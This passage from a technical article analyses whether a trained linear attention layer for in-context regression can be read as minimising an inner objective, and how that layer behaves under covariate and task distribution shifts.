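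Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *A characterization of proximity operators*, prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, even when φ is neither smooth nor convex. Their theorem also covers smooth nonlinear rules for turning b into w, with the rule's matrix of derivatives in place of A. They apply their results to shrinkage rules from signal processing, which pull noisy estimates towards zero. Some rules that engineers had used successfully do not, in general, minimise any penalised least-squares objective, so a method can evidently estimate well without one.

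As an example of the check, let A have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). A is symmetric and its eigenvalues, 3 and 1, are both positive, so w = Ab minimizes ½wᵀA⁻¹w − b·w.

Next, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (−2, 1), so that it is not symmetric. Its inverse has the rows (0.2, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.2). The penalty would therefore need a slope of 0.2w_1 − 0.4w_2 along the first axis and 0.4w_1 + 0.2w_2 along the second. No such penalty exists, because its mixed second derivative would have to be both −0.4 and 0.4. The layer's step Ab still always starts downhill on R, since the slope of R at zero along Ab is −b·Ab, which here equals −(b_1² + b_2²). One can therefore describe the layer as taking a gradient step with a non-symmetric preconditioner, but not as minimising any φ(w) − b·w.

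Finally, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). It is symmetric and all its entries are positive, but its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, with (1, −1) as an eigenvector for −1. For a prompt with inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) and w* = (1, −1), the answers are 0 and 2, and b = (1, −1). The layer returns w = (−1, 1), which is −w*, and R rises from 1 to 4 because the layer performs gradient ascent on the squared error in this direction.

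The fully trained layer always passes the check, since Γ⁻¹ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. A layer that pauses during training at diag(0.826, 0) also passes. Its zero eigenvalue corresponds to a penalty that forbids any nonzero w_2. When the key and query matrices are separate, the architecture doesn't force A to be symmetric, and a finite training run will leave small differences between its off-diagonal entries. A strict check would reject almost every such layer, so it makes more sense to compare the size of the asymmetry with the variation between training runs.

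### Which direction is down

Rescaling with the constant −1 reverses the signs of both W^PV and W^KQ and leaves every prediction unchanged. One version of the layer multiplies each answer by its input's similarity to the query, and the other multiplies the negatives of both. Someone who inspected only W^PV could wrongly conclude that the second version pushes its predictions away from the answers.

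Multiplying the two matrices together removes this ambiguity, but the sign of the product still depends on a convention outside the layer. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues multiply the layer's output by −1 to get the prediction, as do Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, whereas Zhang, Frei and Bartlett use the output directly. Suppose a one-dimensional layer has the product −0.5. On the running prompt, using its output directly gives w = −2.5 and raises R from 5 to about 25.3. Multiplying the output by −1 gives w = 2.5 and lowers R from 5 to about 0.3.

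Which objective the weights fit also depends on what the numbers in the answer slot stand for. Starting from zero, a step of gradient ascent on the squared error for answers y_i gives the same w as a step of descent for answers −y_i, so we can't tell from the weights alone which description is right. Larger networks can also adapt to a reversed sign. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) reports that models retrained with gradient ascent in their inner loop performed about as well as before.

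No convention about the output or the labels can remove mixed signs among the eigenvalues. Reversing the overall sign turns eigenvalues of 3 and −1 into −3 and 1, so the layer still climbs in one direction and descends in the other.

### Simplicity and training history

Preferring the simplest account does not single out the squared error, because the answer depends on whether we want a simple objective, a simple optimiser or a simple combination of the two. Every reading includes the matrix Γ. The gradient-step reading has Γ in the optimiser and also requires a starting point and a number of steps. The exact-minimum reading requires neither of those, but has Γ in the objective. The simplest objective that still depends on the prompt is the linear function −b·w, which has no minimum and which hardly anyone would propose as the layer's goal. The shortest description is w = Γ⁻¹b, which has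 no objective.

Training could not have favoured one of the three readings over another, because the training loss depends on the weights only through the predictions, and all three readings describe the same weights and predictions. The use of squared error on the query in training is a better reason to think the layer learned to reduce squared error on the context, but it does not settle the question. The maze agent differs because its two possible goals lead to different behaviour in some mazes, so training on more varied mazes could separate them. Training the linear layer on more varied prompts would change its preconditioner, but the new preconditioner would again have several readings.

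A layer's training history can still show what its calculation is useful for. Mahankali and colleagues showed that training brings w as close as possible to the ridge solution, which is a good reason to describe the layer as an approximation to ridge regression. But training with noise and training without it can produce the same preconditioner, even though the ideal method is ridge regression with noise and plain least squares without it. If the history determined the objective, two layers with identical weights would have different objectives.

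Mahankali and colleagues extend the point to tasks with isotropic inputs and answers that come from a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights. Under mild conditions, the layer with the lowest training loss still takes one gradient step on a linear regression objective. They explain that the architecture probably prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the answers. If so, the form of the learned rule is much stronger evidence about what the layer can compute than about the tasks it was trained on.

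### The same limit in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward. Choosing one requires a further criterion, such as preferring the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin.

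Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. They describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer cannot help. The linear layer presents the same problem, since its formula gives its output on every prompt and the task is to divide that formula into an objective and an optimiser. Their examples have close counterparts:

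| Planner and reward | Counterpart in the layer |
|---|---|
| A planner that ignores the reward, with zero reward | Output Ab, with no objective |
| A planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward for exactly the observed actions | Minimise ½‖w − Ab‖² |
| A planner that minimises immediate reward, with the opposite reward | Maximise −½‖w − Ab‖² |
| A planner and reward that people would find reasonable | One step from zero on R, or the exact minimum of Q |

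The objective ½‖w − Ab‖² fits every matrix A, including those that failed the symmetry and sign checks, because the layer's own output is built into it. The checks exclude this objective because they require the answers to enter only through b·w.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward. They show that in any reasonable programming language, the first three pairs in the table are among the simplest that fit the policy. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward changes the length very little, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. They concede that the result depends on the language, because one could design a language that gives the preferred pair a very short description. They also argue, less formally, that the reasonable account of a human is much more complex than these degenerate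 pairs, because human biases are intricate. This last argument does not apply to the layer, because R and Q both have short formulas.

The choice of objective matters when somebody wants to improve on the layer's behaviour, which is a common reason for inferring a reward. Suppose an engineer replaces the layer with a perfect optimiser for whichever objective seems right. On the running prompt, minimising R gives w = 2, the correct answer. Minimising Q gives 2.5, as before, and minimising the ridge objective gives 1.43. Minimising −5w makes w grow without limit.

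Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which cannot come from observation alone. For the linear layer, fairly modest assumptions are enough. Suppose the inner loss is an average over the examples of some function ℓ of the error w·x_i − y_i. At w = 0 each error is −y_i, so the gradient is a multiple of b on every prompt only if the slope of ℓ is proportional to the error. That makes ℓ the squared error, up to scale and an added constant. Now suppose instead that the layer always reaches the minimum of its objective, and that the answers enter only through b·w. The gradient of the penalty must then be Γw, which makes the objective Q, up to an added constant. Each assumption allows only one objective, and the weights fit both assumptions equally well.

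## Differences on the training distribution

The mesa-objective and the training loss take different variables, so we can only compare them through something that both determine, which here is the best w for each prompt. For an inner objective F, this is the w that minimises F, which we call its solution, w_F. For the training loss, it is the w with the lowest expected query error given the context. This w, written ŵ, is the average of all the vectors w* that could have produced the context, weighted by their probability.

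An inner objective differs from the training loss if w_F and ŵ give different predictions on some of the prompts that occur in training. The size of the difference is

D = ½ E[(w_F − ŵ)ᵀ Λ (w_F − ŵ)],

which is the training loss that a predictor would add by using w_F in place of ŵ. The standard here is the best of all possible predictors, not the best that one layer can compute. A fully trained layer meets the narrower standard by definition, so that standard could never reveal a difference.

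Two objectives can also differ in form and still have D = 0. On the running prompt, the query error and the squared error on the context, R, have different curvatures, but both are minimised at w = 2. The difference in form still affects a weak optimiser, because a single gradient step from w = 0 reaches w = 2 with a step size of 1 on the query error but 0.4 on R.

When the context has fewer examples than dimensions, R has many solutions. For example, with the single input (1, 1) and the answer 2, every w whose entries add up to 2 makes R zero. If w* is standard normal, the ideal w is the shortest of these vectors, (1, 1). R agrees with the training loss only if we add a rule for choosing among the solutions.

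Noise in the answers changes the conclusion about R. The table again uses the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), for a layer trained on two examples per prompt. Q is the objective the layer minimises exactly.

| | Exact answers in training | Noise of variance 1 in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, ŵ | 2 | 1.67 |
| Solution of R | 2 | 2 |
| Solution of Q, and the layer's output | 2.5 | 2 |

R agrees with the training loss only when the answers are exact, and Q agrees in neither case. With noise, D is infinite for R because both inputs are sometimes close to zero, and least squares then divides the noise by a tiny number. A perfect minimiser of R would therefore have a much higher training loss than the layer, whose loss is 0.30. With ten examples per prompt, least squares does better than the layer, with a loss of 0.063 compared with 0.115.

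### The distance from ridge regression

For normally distributed w* and noise, ŵ is the ridge regression solution. Lemma 1 of Mahankali and colleagues turns this into a statement about the layer's training loss. In the notation used here, with isotropic inputs,

L(θ) = C + ½ E‖w − ŵ‖²,

where w is the layer's model for the prompt and C doesn't depend on θ.

The proof fixes a context and a query. It splits the error of the layer's prediction into the error of the ridge prediction and the gap between the two predictions. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term. The ridge prediction is the average of the correct answer given the context, so its error averages zero and the cross term vanishes. Averaging the squared gap over queries then gives ‖w − ŵ‖². (For other inputs, the same argument gives a distance weighted by Λ.)

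The one-dimensional layer with two exact examples has C = 0, so all of its remaining loss of 0.25 is distance from the ideal. With noise of variance 1, C is about 0.231, so only 0.069 of the layer's loss of 0.30 is avoidable.

A single layer can't remove this distance. In one dimension with exact answers, the ideal multiplies b by 1/S, which is 0.4 for a prompt with S = 2.5 and 2 for a prompt with S = 0.5. The layer multiplies b by 0.5 for both prompts.

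Their Lemma 2 shows that the same training loss is also a constant plus half the average squared distance from one gradient step with the best step size. The one-dimensional case is easy to check:

L(a) = a² − a + ½ = ¼ + (a − ½)².

The last term is half the average squared distance between ab and ½b. Ranking layers by distance from ridge regression therefore gives the same order as ranking them by distance from a gradient step, and training that pushes a layer towards one also pushes it towards the other.

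How much the remaining distance adds to the layer's error depends on the noise. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, compared the trained layer with optimally tuned ridge regression. The two are different estimators, but their expected errors match up to a constant factor when the noise is at least comparable to the signal and test prompts are about as long as training prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore call the layer a "statistical shortcut" to the optimal method. The result doesn't apply when answers are exact, because the ideal error can then be zero while the layer's is not.

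### Shrinkage in the weak direction

The example with Λ = diag(1, 0.1) and N = 10 has exact answers, and ten examples are plenty to determine two weights. The ideal is therefore w* itself. The trained layer returns Γ⁻¹b, with Γ = diag(1.21, 0.22) from the formula derived earlier. Averaged over contexts with w* held fixed, b equals Λw*, so the layer's model averages

(1/1.21) w*_1 = 0.83 w*_1 and (0.1/0.22) w*_2 = 0.45 w*_2.

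It recovers about 83% of the true weight in the strong direction and 45% in the weak one.

Using Λ⁻¹ as the preconditioner would remove this bias, but the estimated weights would then vary too much from one context to the next. Let ρ be the variance of this unshrunk estimate in one direction. It comes from the same two sources as the corrections in Γ. Fluctuations in the spread of the inputs contribute 2/N = 0.2 in each direction. Chance correlations between the two inputs add 0.01 in the strong direction and 1.0 in the weak one, where the effect to be measured is small and the interference is large.

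If the layer recovers a share s of the weight on average, that direction adds

½λ[(1 − s)² + s²ρ]

to the training loss. The first term is the cost of bias and the second the cost of variance. The sum is smallest at s = 1/(1 + ρ), which gives the two shares above.

| Direction | ρ | Loss at s = 0 | Loss at the trained share | Loss at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.105 |
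| Weak | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 0.55 | 0.114 | 0.165 |

In the weak direction, using an estimate that is right on average is worse than ignoring the direction. The risk formulas of Wu and colleagues give twice these totals because they leave out the factor of ½.

The trace term in Γ, which Ahn and colleagues call a regulariser, causes most of this shrinkage. The shrinkage compensates for the layer's use of one preconditioner for every context, whereas ordinary regularisation protects an estimate against noise in the answers, which have none here. When S equals Λ exactly, the shrinkage only makes the estimate worse. For w* = (1, 1), the layer then returns (0.83, 0.45), although the prompt contains enough information to find (1, 1).

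This counts as a difference between objectives under only one of two readings of the weights. If the layer takes a step on R, its objective agrees perfectly with the training loss, and the shortfall arises because its optimiser stops before reaching the minimum. If the layer instead minimises Q, it does so perfectly, but Q differs from the training loss by D = 0.114. The missing 17% and 55% are the same under both readings, and longer training prompts would shrink them. With N = 100, the layer recovers 98% and 89% in the two directions, and both figures approach 100% as N grows.

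### Answers from a nonlinear function

So far the answers have been linear in the inputs, so the ideal predictor was itself one of the linear models that R compares. For isotropic inputs, the best layer still takes one plain gradient step on linear least squares when the answers are nonlinear, as Theorem 3 of Mahankali and colleagues shows. There the answers are f(x_i) plus noise, with f drawn at random for each prompt, and the theorem makes two symmetry assumptions about f:

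- Rotating the inputs doesn't change the distribution of f.
- f and −f are equally likely.

A fully connected neural network of any depth and width satisfies both conditions if the weights in its first and last layers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The choice of function family affects only the step size.

The proof follows the proof for the linear case, with ŵ replaced by the best linear predictor given the context. The symmetry between f and −f eliminates the terms that contain no answers or only their squares, as the symmetry between w* and −w* did in the linear case. The preconditioner has to be a multiple of the identity because rotation symmetry makes all directions equivalent.

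A cubic function shows how large the resulting error can be. Let y = hx³ in one dimension, where x is standard normal and h is a standard normal number drawn for each prompt. One exact example with a nonzero input determines h, so the ideal predictor makes no errors. With very long contexts in training and at test, the trained layer gives w = 3h. For h = 1, it predicts 3 at x_q = 1, where the true value is 1, and 6 at x_q = 2, where the true value is 8. Its mean squared error is 6, compared with 15 for always predicting zero.

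A better optimiser for R would have removed the difference in the shrinkage example, but it wouldn't here, because the solution of R is also 3h in a long context. The solutions themselves differ under all three readings of the weights, since each reading describes the choice of a linear model.

*On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025) supports Mahankali and colleagues' explanation that the architecture is responsible. It proves that, for normally distributed inputs and any fixed target function, no stack of linear attention layers has a lower expected squared error than the best linear function of the query plus a constant. In the cubic example, that bound is 6 when averaged over h, and the single layer already reaches it in the long-context limit.

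The limit disappears when a suitable feed-forward layer, which transforms each token separately, comes before the attention layer. Sun and colleagues use one that multiplies pairs of input features. The attention layer can then take a gradient step on a least-squares loss over the products as well as the original inputs. For random quadratic functions of two inputs, they construct weights that give an expected squared error of 7/n after n examples. Adding the feed-forward layer changes the inner objective but not the training loss, which is still the expected squared error.

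### Predicting the next item

Next-token training introduces another source of error, which longer contexts don't remove. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* studies sequences in which x_{t+1} = Wx_t, with no noise. Each sequence has its own W, a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are complex numbers with absolute value 1, so every coordinate rotates in the complex plane without changing size. According to the paper's conference slides, the optimal method is to fit W by least squares to the past pairs of neighbouring items and apply it to the latest item. Minimizing the inner least-squares loss is therefore also optimal for the training loss.

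The paper proves that, under two conditions, gradient flow trains the layer to take one plain gradient step on this loss from W = 0. The first is that the two weight blocks that matter start as multiples of the identity, with the other relevant weights at zero. The second is that certain mixed averages of the coordinates of the first item, x_1, are zero, which is true whenever the coordinates are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments. *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024) had already found a gradient step in a trained layer of this kind, for transition matrices that are orthogonal and commute with one another.

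A normally distributed x_1 meets the condition, yet the trained layer fails to recover the process. On average, its prediction in each coordinate tends to one fifth of the true value as the training sequences grow, whatever the length of the test context. One dimension is enough to see why. Every item in a sequence has the same size as x_1, so the average of |x_i|² is x_1² however long the sequence is. The layer multiplies this average by a fixed step size a, and its prediction is

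a x_1² × (the true next item).

The squared error is x_1²(1 − ax_1²)², and its average for standard normal x_1 is 1 − 6a + 15a². The best step size is therefore a = 1/5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.4, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. At this step size, the prediction is one fifth of the true value when x_1 = 1 and nine fifths when x_1 = 3.

In the regression task, a long context brings S close to Λ, which is the same for every prompt, so a fixed preconditioner works well. In these sequences, S depends on the scale of each sequence's starting point. The layer succeeds when all sequences share one scale. For example, if x_1 has a single nonzero coordinate, always equal to c or −c, training finds the step size 1/c² and long contexts give correct predictions. Simulations with five-dimensional sequences of length 100 confirmed both results, and initializing the weights randomly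 did not change how accurate the predictions were.

If every sequence starts from a vector of ones, the trained layer takes a plain gradient descent step only if the experimenters hold the off-diagonal weights at zero. Without that constraint, the weight matrices in the simulation became dense, with strong diagonals. This looks like a preconditioned step, but nobody has proved yet that it is one.

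Noise doesn't cure the problem of scale. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, consider x_t = wx_{t−1} plus noise of variance σ², where w lies in a range between 0 and 1. In a long sequence, the variance of x_t approaches σ²/(1 − w²). With σ² = 1 this is 1.33 for w = 0.5 and 5.26 for w = 0.9, so the spread of the inputs depends on the very number that the layer has to estimate. Their layer, with some weights fixed at zero, ends up predicting

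(α_1 w + α_2) σ²/(1 − w²) × x_T,

where α_1 and α_2 come from the trained weights. A correct prediction requires α_1 w + α_2 to equal w(1 − w²)/σ². A straight line can't match a cubic over a whole range, so the worst-case error stays above a positive constant at any context length. Cole and colleagues expect the same for a general single layer but have not proved it.

Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, add a hidden state that evolves linearly with noise, and the layer sees only one noisy number y_t per time step. Their attention is causally masked, so each position can use only earlier ones. They train a single layer to predict only the item after the last position, and in that case the mask makes no difference. The mask matters more in deeper models. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal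 for in-context learning*, find that under one construction of the weights, masked layers follow online gradient descent, which may miss the least-squares solution even with unlimited examples.

Vladarean and colleagues prove that when each token pairs one observation with the next, the optimal layer takes one gradient step from zero on a least-squares loss for predicting y_{t+1} from y_t alone. The proof assumes that a transition matrix and its negative are equally likely. The solution of this loss can predict poorly. Suppose the hidden state has two parts, both starting at 1, which are multiplied by 0.9 and −0.9 at each step, and y_t is their sum. Without noise, the observations are 2, 0, 1.62, 0, and the next is 1.31. Every product of neighbouring observations is zero, so the least-squares weight and the prediction are both zero. Predicting from two steps back would be exact, since y_{t+2}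 = 0.81y_t. The difference here arises because the experimenters paired only neighbouring observations in the tokens, so the layer never compares observations two steps apart.

Wider windows put several past observations in each token. As the window grows, its best linear predictor approaches the Kalman filter, the optimal method for a known system. But the trained layer no longer takes a plain gradient step. Vladarean and colleagues find that its calculation resembles two steps of a generalised preconditioned conjugate gradient method, which builds each search direction partly from earlier ones. In two experiments with windows of four, the layer's search direction had cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.93 with the method's. This part of their account is empirical and, as they say, preliminary.

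The weight blocks r and g, which are zero in the regression task, are large in the time-series task. With a window of two, the largest entry of r is 1.31, compared with −1.94 for the corner value c. In a time series, unlike in regression, the inputs come from the system the layer has to predict, so terms that contain only inputs can improve the prediction.

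## Differences that appear when the data change

On long prompts from the training distribution, the trained layer's fixed preconditioner nearly cancels the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. If the test inputs come from a different distribution, it no longer does, and the layer can be badly wrong on prompts that least squares would solve exactly.

### Larger inputs

With exact answers b = Sw*, so the layer predicts x_q·Γ⁻¹Sw*. Let the test inputs have covariance Λ′. With long training prompts Γ approaches Λ, and with long test prompts S approaches Λ′, so the prediction approaches

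x_q·Λ⁻¹Λ′w*

when the right answer is x_q·w*. The two agree for every task and query only if Λ′ = Λ. A change of this kind is a covariate shift: the rule that turns inputs into answers is the same as before, and only the distribution of the inputs has moved.

Suppose that Λ = I and the test inputs are twice as large, so their covariance is 4I. The predictions are then four times the right answer. The error is three times the right answer, so the squared error is nine times that of always predicting zero. More generally, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett point out that scaling the inputs by c scales the prediction by c² relative to the right answer.

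The effect also occurs with short prompts. For example, a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, with inputs in metres. The layer with step size ½ predicts 7.5, while the right answer is 6. If the inputs are recorded in half-metres instead, the pairs become (2, 2) and (4, 4) and the query becomes 6, but the right answer is still 6. Now b = (4 + 16)/2 = 10, so the layer returns w = 5 and predicts 30. Least squares gives w = 1 and predicts 6, as it would in any units.

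If the shift multiplies the variance of every input by v, the long-context prediction is v times the right answer and the squared error is (v − 1)² times that of always answering zero. The layer therefore does worse than zero once the variance more than doubles, which takes inputs only about 1.41 times as large. For shorter prompts, with test prompts as long as the training prompts, the ratio is

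1 − v(2 − v)/(1 + (d + 1)/N),

which also passes 1 at v = 2. This is the usual stability limit of gradient descent: a step increases a quadratic loss when the step size times the curvature exceeds 2. Shrinking the inputs is less dangerous. At v = ¼ the long-context prediction is a quarter of the right answer, which is poor but still better than zero.

A shift can cause errors as large without changing the total variance. Let the training variances be 1 and 0.1 and the test variances 0.1 and 1. Then Λ⁻¹Λ′ = diag(0.1, 10), and for w* = (1, 1) the layer returns (0.1, 10). Shifting the mean of the inputs also changes the predictions, because S averages x², not the squared distance from the mean. If the training inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, moving only the test mean to 1 doubles S and so doubles the predictions.

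In all these cases R is still lowest at w*, while the minimum of Q moves to Λ⁻¹Λ′w*. As with shrinkage, whether the inner objective is at fault depends on how the weights are interpreted. But the shift does show, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, that the layer cannot be running least squares, because least squares is unaffected by the scale of the inputs. This holds however similar the layer's predictions are to those of least squares in training. Garg and colleagues had seen the same failure in their 12-layer transformer.

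### New tasks and new queries

Other changes do almost no harm. Zhang and colleagues derive what the linear layer does under each type of shift that Garg and colleagues had tested experimentally.

A task shift changes how the answers depend on the inputs. In training, w* comes from a standard normal distribution, but the long-context argument doesn't rely on this. As long as Λ⁻¹S is close to the identity, the layer returns approximately w*, even if w* is a hundred times longer than any in training. Noise in the answers averages out over a long context if it is independent of the inputs and has mean zero. If the answers are a nonlinear function of the inputs, the layer approaches the best linear predictor of them.

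A query shift changes the distribution of x_q but not that of the context inputs. The layer's w doesn't depend on the query, so once w is close to w*, the prediction is close to x_q·w* wherever the query lies. Doubling only the query doubles both the prediction and the correct answer. The exception is a short context. If Λ = I, every context input lies along the first axis, and the query lies along the second, then every key-query score is zero and so is the prediction. The prompt contains no information about the weight along the second axis, so the minimum-norm least-squares solution would also predict zero.

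The layer tolerates these shifts because it recomputes b, which carries the task information, from each context. Its preconditioner, however, stays fitted to the training inputs.

### The limit on what longer prompts can do

A longer test prompt ought to help, and up to a point it does. But the layer's weights depend on N, the length of the training prompts, so changing the length is also a change in the data. If the inputs keep the covariance Λ and the test prompt grows without limit, the layer returns Γ⁻¹Λw*. Its remaining error is

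w* − Γ⁻¹Λw* = Γ⁻¹(Γ − Λ)w*.

Γ − Λ is (Λ + (tr Λ)I)/N, so the error in w falls as 1/N and the squared error as 1/N². More test data does not remove this error, because the layer still shrinks its estimates as if the context had only N examples, even when the context is so long that there is no randomness left to correct for.

For Λ = I, Theorem 4.2 of Zhang and colleagues reduces to a formula that is easy to evaluate. As a share of the error of always answering zero, the average squared error is

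(d + 1)/(Mγ²) + ((d + 1)/(N + d + 1))², with γ = 1 + (d + 1)/N.

The first term falls as the test prompt grows, and the second is the floor. With 20 dimensions:

| Examples in the test prompt, M | Trained on N = 40 | Trained on N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.46 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Unlimited | 0.119 | 0.030 |

Least squares would have no error with 20 or more examples. For the layer trained on 40 examples, lengthening the test prompt from 400 examples to 4,000 barely reduces its error. Short prompts cause the opposite problem: a layer trained on 100 examples shrinks its estimates too little for a prompt of 10, and does worse than always predicting zero.

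The floor is higher when the variances differ between directions. For a standard normal w*, Zhang and colleagues bound it by (1 + 2d + d²κ) tr Λ/N², where κ is the largest variance divided by the smallest.

### Training on varied inputs

One possible remedy for covariate shift is to vary the covariance during training. Zhang and colleagues analyzed this theoretically, drawing a new diagonal covariance matrix for each prompt. Their Theorem 4.5 shows that gradient flow from a suitable start still reaches a global minimum, where the layer still has one fixed preconditioner.

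One direction with long prompts is enough to see what goes wrong. If the variance in a given prompt is λ, a layer with preconditioner a returns aλw*. The query has variance λ too, so the squared error, for w* of average squared size 1, averages

E[λ(aλ − 1)²] = E[λ] − 2aE[λ²] + a²E[λ³],

which is lowest at a = E[λ²]/E[λ³]. Zhang and colleagues take λ from the exponential distribution with mean 1, for which these averages are 2 and 6, so that a = 1/3. The layer then predicts λ/3 times the right answer. That is correct only for prompts with λ = 3, and only about one prompt in twenty has a variance that high or higher. Averaged over prompts, the prediction is a third of the right answer. The step size is this small because prompts with large inputs produce the largest errors and so dominate the training loss.

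On these prompts, a layer trained with a fixed variance of 1 has a = 1 and an average squared error of 3, compared with 1 for always answering zero. Varied training lowers the layer's error to 1/3. Least squares would lower it to zero, but the layer cannot divide by the prompt's variance, so more varied data can only improve the compromise across variances.

Someone outside the layer can make the correction instead. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, study a simplified version of softmax attention and adjust its temperature, the number that divides the key-query scores. If the shift multiplies every input variance by the same factor, the best temperature approaches that factor as the context grows. Their simulations confirm that this brings the error back close to that of the best possible predictor.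 In the linear layer, too, dividing the scores by 4 would exactly undo the damage from doubled inputs. But the formula needs the covariance of the test inputs, so the person who sets the temperature has to know that the data have changed. A single number also can't repair the example with swapped variances, where one weight is ten times too small and the other ten times too large. (Their version of attention subtracts averages, so a shift in the mean of the inputs, which upsets the linear layer, doesn't affect it.)

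Larger transformers handle these changes better, though not perfectly. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression, some with identity covariance and some with the random covariances just described, and tested them on random covariances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9. The models trained on a fixed covariance succeeded at 1 and failed at 4 and 9. Training on random covariances improved the results at the larger scales, but at 9 the error was still higher than that of least squares. So varied training does teach a deeper, nonlinear network to make some adjustment to the scale of the prompt. The models' error also jumped when the test prompt was longer than any training prompt. Zhang and colleagues suspect the position encodings, the learned vectors that mark each place in the sequence, because training never adjusts the vectors for places beyond the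 longest training prompt.

*Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (Pathak, Sen and colleagues, 2023) reports similar limits in a 12-layer transformer, which coped to some extent with inputs scaled by 0.33, 0.5 and 2, but not with much larger shifts. The task is easier in one respect, because every w* comes from a short fixed list that the model can learn in training. This seems to reverse which shifts matter, since the transformer was fairly sensitive to rescaling the vectors on the list, a task shift that a linear layer handles without difficulty. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a transformer which applies the same layers repeatedly is biased toward simple solutions, which helps when answers are noisy but can reduce accuracy when the inputs change scale.

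### When the test tasks differ from the training tasks

The claim that new tasks do no harm holds for long prompts and unlimited training data. With short prompts, the layer uses any regularities in the training tasks to improve its predictions, which become less accurate when the test tasks lack those regularities.

Let the inputs have identity covariance in two dimensions, and let the two entries of w* have variances 1.9 and 0.1 in training, so that most tasks depend mainly on the first input. By the same argument that gave Γ, the best preconditioner for a direction with task variance c is

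c / ((1 + 1/N)c + (total task variance)/N).

With N = 10 this is 0.83 in the first direction and 0.32 in the second. On test prompts of the same length, the squared error as a share of ‖w*‖² is:

- 0.20 for tasks from the training distribution
- 0.18 for tasks that use only the first input
- 0.55 for tasks that use only the second input

A layer trained on tasks with equal variances would have an error of 0.23 in every case. As N grows, both preconditioners approach 1, and the choice of training tasks stops mattering.

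Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, solve a much more general version. The inputs are isotropic and the answers noisy. Training draws a limited number of task vectors from a normal distribution with covariance C_train, and each training prompt uses one of them. Test tasks come from a normal distribution with covariance C_test. To get an exact formula, they let the number of dimensions, the context length and the number of distinct tasks grow in fixed proportion, and the number of prompts grow with the square of the dimension. The test error then has two parts:

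error = (a term that depends on C_test only through its trace) + tr(C_test J)/d.

The matrix J depends on the training set-up. It has the same eigenvectors as C_train, but its eigenvalues are in the opposite order, so it is largest in the directions where training tasks varied least. This ordering has been proved for more than d² training prompts and is conjectured otherwise. The second term therefore adds a larger penalty for test tasks whose directions were rarer in training.

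The simplest measure of this kind uses C_train⁻¹ in place of J. If C_train = diag(1.5, 0.5), testing on the training distribution gives a score of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Swapping the two variances in the test data raises the score to 1.67, and putting all the variance in the first direction lowers it to 0.67. J refines this measure by accounting for what the layer could not learn, since few tasks, short contexts or noisy answers can make a direction of C_train hard to detect.

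The measure also predicts errors in a model other than the one it was derived from. Letey and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, and tested it on many task covariances. The rank correlation between their measure and the transformer's error was 0.99, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the test distributions. However, the simple version with C_train⁻¹ reached 0.96, and every test covariance shared its eigenvectors with C_train. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a nonlinear transformer makes larger errors along directions that were rare in training, but weaker evidence for the exact form of J.

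Two of their results go against the usual advice to train on many varied tasks that resemble the test. First, when the test tasks are poorly aligned with the training tasks, adding more distinct training tasks can raise the error, presumably because a layer that has learned C_train more accurately discounts the rare directions more strongly. Second, when distinct training tasks are scarce, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks use can give a lower test error than training on the test distribution, because the layer learns a few important directions well instead of many badly. This advantage fades as the number of tasks grows, and it must vanish with unlimited training data, since training on the test distribution then minimises the test error itself.

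### An inner training set with false pairs

In the shifts so far, the inner loss has used the correct pairs (x_i, y_i), but von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues describe a case where it does not. They trained a seven-layer softmax transformer to predict the next item of sequences s_1, s_2, … from random linear systems. The trained model's first attention layer binds each token to its predecessor, which gives later layers the pairs (s_1, s_2), (s_2, s_3) and so on.

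The experimenters then gave the model a kind of prompt it had never seen, a regression problem laid out as a sequence:

x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, …, x_n, y_n.

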